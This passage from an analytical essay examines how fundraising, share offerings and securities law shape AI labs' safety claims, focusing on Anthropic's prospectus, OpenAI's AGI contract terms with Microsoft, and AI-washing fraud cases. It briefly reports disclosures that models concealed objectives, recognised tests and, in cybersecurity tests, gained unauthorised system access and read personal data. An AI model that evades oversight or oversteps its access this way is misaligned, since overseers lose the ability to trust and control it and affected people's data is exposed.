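A shortage of cash can't explain all the lapses. Google and Meta pay for their AI work largely from advertising profits, yet Google published a safety report late, both weakened their pledges to pause, and Meta had one of the largest falls in transparency. Anthropic and OpenAI depended far more on outside investors and received the two highest safety scores. This comparison doesn't rule out harm from fundraising, because people worried about AI risk founded both companies, and their scores might have been higher without the boom. But it suggests that competition and rising capability matter even where investors have little direct influence.

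More money can also make a lab more careful. A company with years of cash can postpone a launch and still make payroll, and OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra while investors were offering it tens of billions of dollars. Having money and needing to raise it may therefore have opposite effects on caution. In the race model, funding can likewise increase or reduce caution, because it can either bring in more rivals or make computing power matter more than haste.

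Figures on safety staff and spending would help show whether attention to risk falls when money flows in, but labs rarely publish them. Amodei writes that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to risk, but he doesn't say how large. The transparency index now includes a question about how companies divide their computing power among teams, and the answers could eventually provide a comparable record.

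The best-known figures concern OpenAI and are old. In July 2023 it promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It disbanded the team in May 2024, and former staff told Fortune that the team had never received that share. Kokotajlo told Fortune in August 2024 that the number of employees working on the safety of very powerful AI had fallen from about 30 to 16. Some of those who left joined Anthropic, so part of the work continued there.

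Even good figures would not settle whether attention to risk had fallen, because attention could mean the amount a lab spends on safety or the share of its budget. If a lab's budget grows from $10 billion to $40 billion while safety's share falls from 5% to 2%, its safety spending still rises from $500 million to $800 million. Whether the public is safer depends on how quickly the danger has grown, which neither the amount nor the share measures.

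To separate the causes, a researcher would need a record for each model release. If *T* is the staff time a lab spent on safety testing, one could estimate

*T* = *a* + *bF* + *cR* + *dG* + *u*

where *F* is how soon the lab needed to raise money, *R* is whether a rival had just released a competing model, *G* is how much more capable the new model was than the last, and *u* is everything else. Pressure from fundraising would make *b* negative after allowing for the other two. The estimate needs periods when funding and competition moved separately, such as November 2026, when many investors drew back while labs kept releasing models. The embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI are well placed to collect the data, since they could log when testing of each model began, how many people worked on it and which tests the lab dropped.

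## Prospectuses, contracts and fraud cases

A false statement in a prospectus can cost a lab billions of dollars, while exaggerating in an essay or a launch post risks little more than embarrassment. Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly on 26 October 2026, within about three months of a safety report and an essay by its chief executive on some of the same subjects. Readers can therefore compare what the company says with and without a legal penalty for false statements.

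### What the law punishes

Under Section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an offering can sue if the registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus, misstated an important fact or left out one that would have changed its meaning. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care, but the company can't. Investors who sue over a misleading interview usually have to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

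A buyer who sues can recover the difference between the offering price and the shares' value at the time of the suit. Anthropic priced the 980 million shares in its offering at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). If a false statement made the shares fall to $60, the damages could reach 980 million × $23, or about $22.5 billion. They would be smaller if the company proved that part of the fall had another cause.

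The US Supreme Court ruled in 2015, in a case about the pharmacy company Omnicare, that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement just because it turns out to be wrong. It can still mislead if the company leaves out facts that undermine it. Section 11 therefore makes companies liable for honest mistakes about facts but largely not for sincere overoptimism. Investors also lose the right to sue three years after the offering, long before anyone can check a ten-year forecast.

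Listed companies have more freedom to make forecasts. Under a 1995 law, investors generally can't win a lawsuit over a forecast if the company labelled it as one and gave meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. They also lose if they can't prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false. Congress excluded first share offerings from this protection because buyers have little record for judging a new company's forecasts. Anthropic could therefore safely publish some predictions in 2027 that might have exposed it to lawsuits if they had appeared in its prospectus. If its official forecasts become bolder now that it has listed, and no news about its models explains the change, the risk of liability probably made its earlier forecasts more cautious.

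An older and narrower protection does apply to first offerings. Courts may dismiss a complaint about a forecast if specific warnings surrounded it, because a reasonable investor would have read both. Lawyers therefore have a strong reason to add warnings and hardly any reason to remove them, since another page costs almost nothing and leaving out a risk that later materialises could lose a case. Investors can infer from a long list of dangers that the company has thought of them, but they learn very little about how likely it considers them.

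### Claims about the business and its models

Anthropic's accounts showed weaker results than some earlier descriptions of its finances. Karpf had written that the company reported two profitable quarters in a row. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 but an operating loss of $693 million over the first half, so the company must have lost about $1.7 billion in the first quarter. It had another operating loss of $567 million in the third.

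*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that put the third quarter's "adjusted" operating margin at 11%, which would be a profit of about $1.9 billion. This could be consistent with the official loss, which included $2 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations, because an adjusted figure may leave out such costs. A company can choose its adjustments, but the accounts in a prospectus must follow standard rules.

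There are no standard rules for describing what a model can do. Anthropic said in its prospectus that it believed AI would change every sector of the economy more than industrialisation, electricity, semiconductors and the internet had (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). Turner (2026), in *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology*, quotes its belief that AI could cure cancer, Alzheimer's disease and heart disease. These are opinions without dates, so an investor would find it very hard to prove them false. Amodei's spoken forecast about code was much easier to refute because it had a number and a deadline.

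Anthropic chose its words more carefully when it described a result it already had. According to Turner, it credited Claude with discovering a molecular machine that "might have the potential" to become a new biotechnology tool, "perhaps for gene editing". A court could check whether the discovery happened, but the company hedged its claim about the machine's usefulness three times, with "might", "potential" and "perhaps".

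Contracts are another sign of what a company believes. According to Rijo, Anthropic has committed about $895 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all of it for computing. That is 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue of $68 billion, so its managers evidently expect the business to grow. But spread evenly over 20 years, the commitments would cost $45 billion a year, which is less than current revenue. The contracts are a large bet on demand for AI that could make sense even if AI never cured a disease.

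### AI that speeds up AI research

In its June 2026 article on AI that builds itself, Anthropic gave "20XX?" as the date for "closing the loop", the point at which models build and train their successors, and wrote that full self-improvement was not inevitable. By October, self-improvement had become part of the case for buying the company's shares. Mowshowitz considers it the core of the business plan in the prospectus, where Anthropic claimed that it would lose to rivals without self-improvement. The two documents are compatible, because a company can plan for something that may never happen. But investors have more reason than other readers to welcome the possibility of self-improvement.

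The risk section describes the same development as a danger. Anthropic's models write much of its code and "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research", according to a passage quoted in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic’s IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) quotes a warning that a flaw in one model could pass to the next and grow over several generations. Anthropic also conceded that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research "until after it has occurred".

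That concession makes the August safety report less reassuring. The report put the speed-up from AI below a factor of 2, but a lab that might recognise an acceleration only afterwards can't be confident that it is still below a threshold. METR's later study couldn't settle the question either.

On 2 November Anthropic amended the prospectus. Rijo reports that it added a sentence saying that, based on its internal estimates and its expectations for future models, it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress caused by AI. Meeting that definition would bring extra safety rules into force. The August report covered models from mid-July, so the company may have updated its view as its models improved. METR had finished several weeks of work inside Anthropic four days before the amendment, though nothing shows that its findings prompted the change. Liability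 is a third possible cause. The registration statement had to be accurate when it took effect on 18 November, and investors could have sued if Anthropic had left out an estimate that it was about to cross the threshold.

The new sentence is partly an admission against the company's interest, but an investor who worried about the extra rules might still be delighted that AI was speeding up the research.

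### Warnings of catastrophe

Anthropic's risk section was far longer than the one in the prospectus of SpaceX, which owns xAI. The table combines counts from three articles: The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026), which drew on a September draft that Reuters had seen; Ortutay's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026); and Chakravorti's *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (2026).

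| Document | Risk section | Whole text counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September draft | About 80 pages | 261 pages | 31% |
| Anthropic, October filing | 93 pages | 335 pages | 28% |
| Anthropic, October filing | 69,800 words | 240,000 words | 29% |
| SpaceX | About 38 pages | 277 pages | 14% |

Both companies faced the same law, so it can't explain the difference. SpaceX also had to cover the risks of rockets and satellites in its 38 pages. Its warnings about xAI included a passage on the chatbot Grok, whose "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode could produce explicit, abusive or misleading material and attract regulators' attention. Those harms are serious, but a company can notice them without much safety research. xAI's safety score had nearly halved in the year before the offering, and a lab that does less to look for dangers will have fewer to disclose.

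Anthropic also had less freedom to leave AI's risks out of its prospectus, because its leaders had spent years warning the public about them and investors could have quoted those warnings in court. Chakravorti notes that the company also told investors that its public statements about risk "may be used against us in litigation".

In the filing's best-known sentence, which ABC News quotes in full, Anthropic states that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could, without appropriate safeguards, "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company does not give a probability in that sentence or state whether it shares the concern. Amodei's September warning about a swarm of agents was far more specific, with a time limit and an estimate of the damage. Nolan reports that Amodei puts the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to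 25%.

Under Malmendier and Shanthikumar's test, this mismatch between audiences is a possible sign of strategic distortion, but the test doesn't show which statement was distorted. Amodei may have exaggerated for the public, or the company may have toned down its fears for investors. The mismatch may instead have an ordinary legal explanation, since mentioning a risk protects a company, while adding a probability gives investors something to dispute.

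Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down the danger "quite a lot". He objects that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treated most problems of controlling its models as ordinary ones, and understated its willingness to pay for safety. In his reading, the company wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as normal as possible. Journalists had nearly the opposite reaction. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, called the warnings "the wildest IPO risk factors in history". The two judgements can both be right, because Mills was comparing the filing with other companies' prospectuses, while Mowshowitz was comparing it with what he and many of Anthropic's own staff believe about AI.

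The passages on measurement are more informative than the sentence about humanity because they affect how far readers can trust the company's other assessments. According to Nolan, Anthropic wrote that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment with its intentions "may decline as a result". The Straits Times also quotes an admission that models' awareness of being tested is "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety".

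The August safety report is more precise about the same problem. Anthropic listed as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, but still judged it "very unlikely" that they had severe, pervasive misalignment that it had failed to detect. If they did, it thought its safeguards were only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The safety report is more useful than the prospectus to anyone judging the danger, because it shows roughly how worried the company is rather than only that something could go wrong. However, a mistake in the safety report carries a much smaller legal risk.

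Anthropic was also specific about events that had already happened. US courts have let investors sue companies that described a risk as hypothetical when it had already happened. According to Mills, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. One model found a password, used it to become an administrator and read someone's personal information. Anthropic added that it had found no evidence of the models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

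The prospectus and Amodei's September essay agree more about the pace of development than the headlines suggested. The Straits Times quotes Anthropic's statement that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models is inherent to staying at the frontier, and notes that the company released one ten days after the essay. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as ruling out a slowdown by Anthropic alone, and the essay had not promised one.

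The September draft gave no figure for safety spending and described the returns on it as unclear. Anthropic had separately disclosed that safety work used about 6% of its AI research computing in a sample week in July. Amodei describes the company's effort on risk as "a substantial fraction", which suggests a larger share than 6%, though computing power is only part of the effort.

Chakravorti objects that the law requires a prospectus to cover harm to other people only where it might become a cost to shareholders. He found one passing mention of people relying too much on AI, and nothing about workers losing skills. He has a stake in the argument, because he runs a register of AI harms and wants companies to file a second document based on such records, but he is correct about what a risk section is for.

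Investors bought the shares despite the warnings. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) proposed 825 million shares at $70 to $78. A day later the company sold 980 million at $83. Some buyers probably thought the warnings were just legal caution. Others may have believed them and bought anyway, because human extinction would make every other investment worthless too.

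### Softer forecasts of job losses

In May 2026 Altman said he had been "pretty wrong" about AI's economic impact. He had expected it to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then. Amodei had also changed his emphasis that month. Rogelberg (2026), in *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs*, linked the two statements to the share offerings their companies were preparing. OpenAI announced its confidential filing less than two weeks after Altman spoke.

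Altman had good evidence for his new view, although its timing is suspicious. Rogelberg cites the Yale Budget Lab, which had found no significant change since ChatGPT appeared in the mix of occupations or in how long people in jobs exposed to AI stayed unemployed. However, technology companies had laid off more than 115,000 people by late May, nearly as many as in all of 2025, and several cited AI. Altman added that the danger "still may" arrive.

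Amodei changed his forecast less than the headline implied. His claim about what AI can do is as bold as before, but he now assumes stronger demand. In May 2025 he said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years, so the deadline has not passed. A year later he argued that if AI does 90% of a job, people will concentrate on the remaining 10% and become ten times as productive. That preserves every job only if customers buy ten times as much. If they buy five times as much, half the jobs disappear, the same share as in his original warning.

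It's also unclear whether investors prefer the softer version. Software that replaces workers could earn more than software that helps them, so a lab trying to impress shareholders might predict more job losses. Reassurance is more likely meant for politicians and voters, and a company about to go public has reasons to avoid conflict with either group.

A comparison with people who weren't preparing an offering helps only a little. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman had predicted that AI could automate most office work within 18 months, and Rogelberg reports no retreat by him. That fits the theory that the listings mattered, but he is only one person. David Solomon of Goldman Sachs had dismissed the fears since at least late 2025, before the two chief executives softened, but his bank then led the sale of Anthropic's shares, so he wasn't neutral either. Five months later, Anthropic's prospectus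 included job displacement among its risks, as Chakravorti notes. If the company softened its message for investors, it didn't do so in the prospectus, where leaving out the risk could have led to a lawsuit.

### When a finding of AGI changed who got paid

OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its largest early investor, once licensed to Microsoft only the technology developed before OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), and OpenAI's board would decide when that had happened. OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had a reason to dispute the declaration.

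OpenAI defined AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, which was too vague for a contract worth billions. In December 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had privately agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would have achieved AGI once its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits for its early investors. Profits are easier to audit than intelligence, but they also depend on pricing and competition, so a mediocre system with a monopoly might qualify when a brilliant one sold at cost would not.

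In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including those developed after AGI. But OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue, reportedly 20%, only until the panel confirmed AGI. OpenAI then expected annualised revenue of about $20 billion, so each year's delay in the panel's finding would have cost it around $4 billion. With that much at stake, neither side could trust the other's judgement, so they agreed to independent evaluation.

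The two companies removed that incentive in April 2026. Under the revised agreement, OpenAI's payments run until 2030 regardless of its technical progress, up to a total cap. No panel had confirmed AGI when the agreement was revised. Although both companies had expert staff and access to the models, they found it simpler to fix a date than to rely on anyone's assessment of what the models could do.

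### Risk warnings in annual reports

Listed companies must also describe their main risks each year. In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), Lucas Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues studied more than 30,000 annual reports by over 7,000 US-listed companies. The share that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 4% in 2020 to more than 43% in 2024. Many of the warnings were generic, with little about how the company would reduce the danger. The Conference Board, a business research group, found an even steeper rise among the largest companies, from 12% of the S&P 500 disclosing a material AI risk in 2023 to 72% in 2025.

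Companies thus wrote more about risk during the boom, but they didn't necessarily become more careful. They were also using more AI, and lawyers copy warnings that other companies have published. Readers learn little about a company from a phrase that appears in hundreds of reports. The studies mostly cover companies that buy AI or build it into products, and these companies mainly list legal, competitive and reputational risks.

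### AI washing

AI washing means making false or exaggerated claims to investors or customers about a company's use of AI, and an investment boom rewards it. In 2019 the investment firm MMC Ventures examined 2,830 European start-ups classed as AI companies and found no evidence that AI mattered to the products of 40% of them. Companies with the label attracted 15% to 50% more funding than other software firms. Outside websites had applied some of the labels, so not all of the 40% had misled anyone, but few had a reason to object to a label associated with more funding.

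Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau studied companies that adopted internet-style names during the dot-com boom. In *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (2001), they found that the companies' shares gained about 74% more than the market over the ten days around the announcement of the new name. The size of the gain didn't depend on how much of a company's business involved the internet.

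The table describes three American enforcement cases. The SEC brought the first two. Both the SEC and federal prosecutors brought the third, and the figures for that case are allegations.

| Company | What it claimed | What the authorities found or alleged | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, an investment adviser | Its AI used clients' personal data to choose investments | It had not built that capability | $225,000 penalty, March 2024 |
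| Presto Automation, a supplier to restaurants | Its voice system removed the need for staff to take drive-through orders | The early version belonged to another company, and most orders on its own version needed human help | Order to stop, no fine, January 2025 |
| Nate, a shopping app | AI completed more than 90% of purchases without human help | The true rate was effectively zero, and contractors in the Philippines placed the orders | Fraud charges against its founder, April 2025 |

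Delphia's case is hard to explain as sincere overoptimism. The company admitted to SEC examiners in 2021 that it had not used its clients' data in this way, yet it kept making the claim until 2023. Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, raised more than $42 million, and prosecutors alleged that he hid the true automation rate even from most employees. If he did, the internal assessment differed from the public one, as we would expect if the overstatement was deliberate.

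All three were small businesses, and the disputed claims concerned simple facts about the present, which investigators could settle by checking who owned the software or counting the orders that people had handled. OpenAI and Anthropic clearly have powerful models, so the nearest equivalent at a large lab would be a false figure for how much work its models do without human help. Regulators would find it much harder to prosecute a forecast about superintelligence, or a safety report that rates a risk as low.

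The cases also can't show how common such fraud is, because authorities pursue the ones they can prove. Penalties are not always large enough to deter other companies. Delphia's penalty was about half of one per cent of the amount Nate raised.
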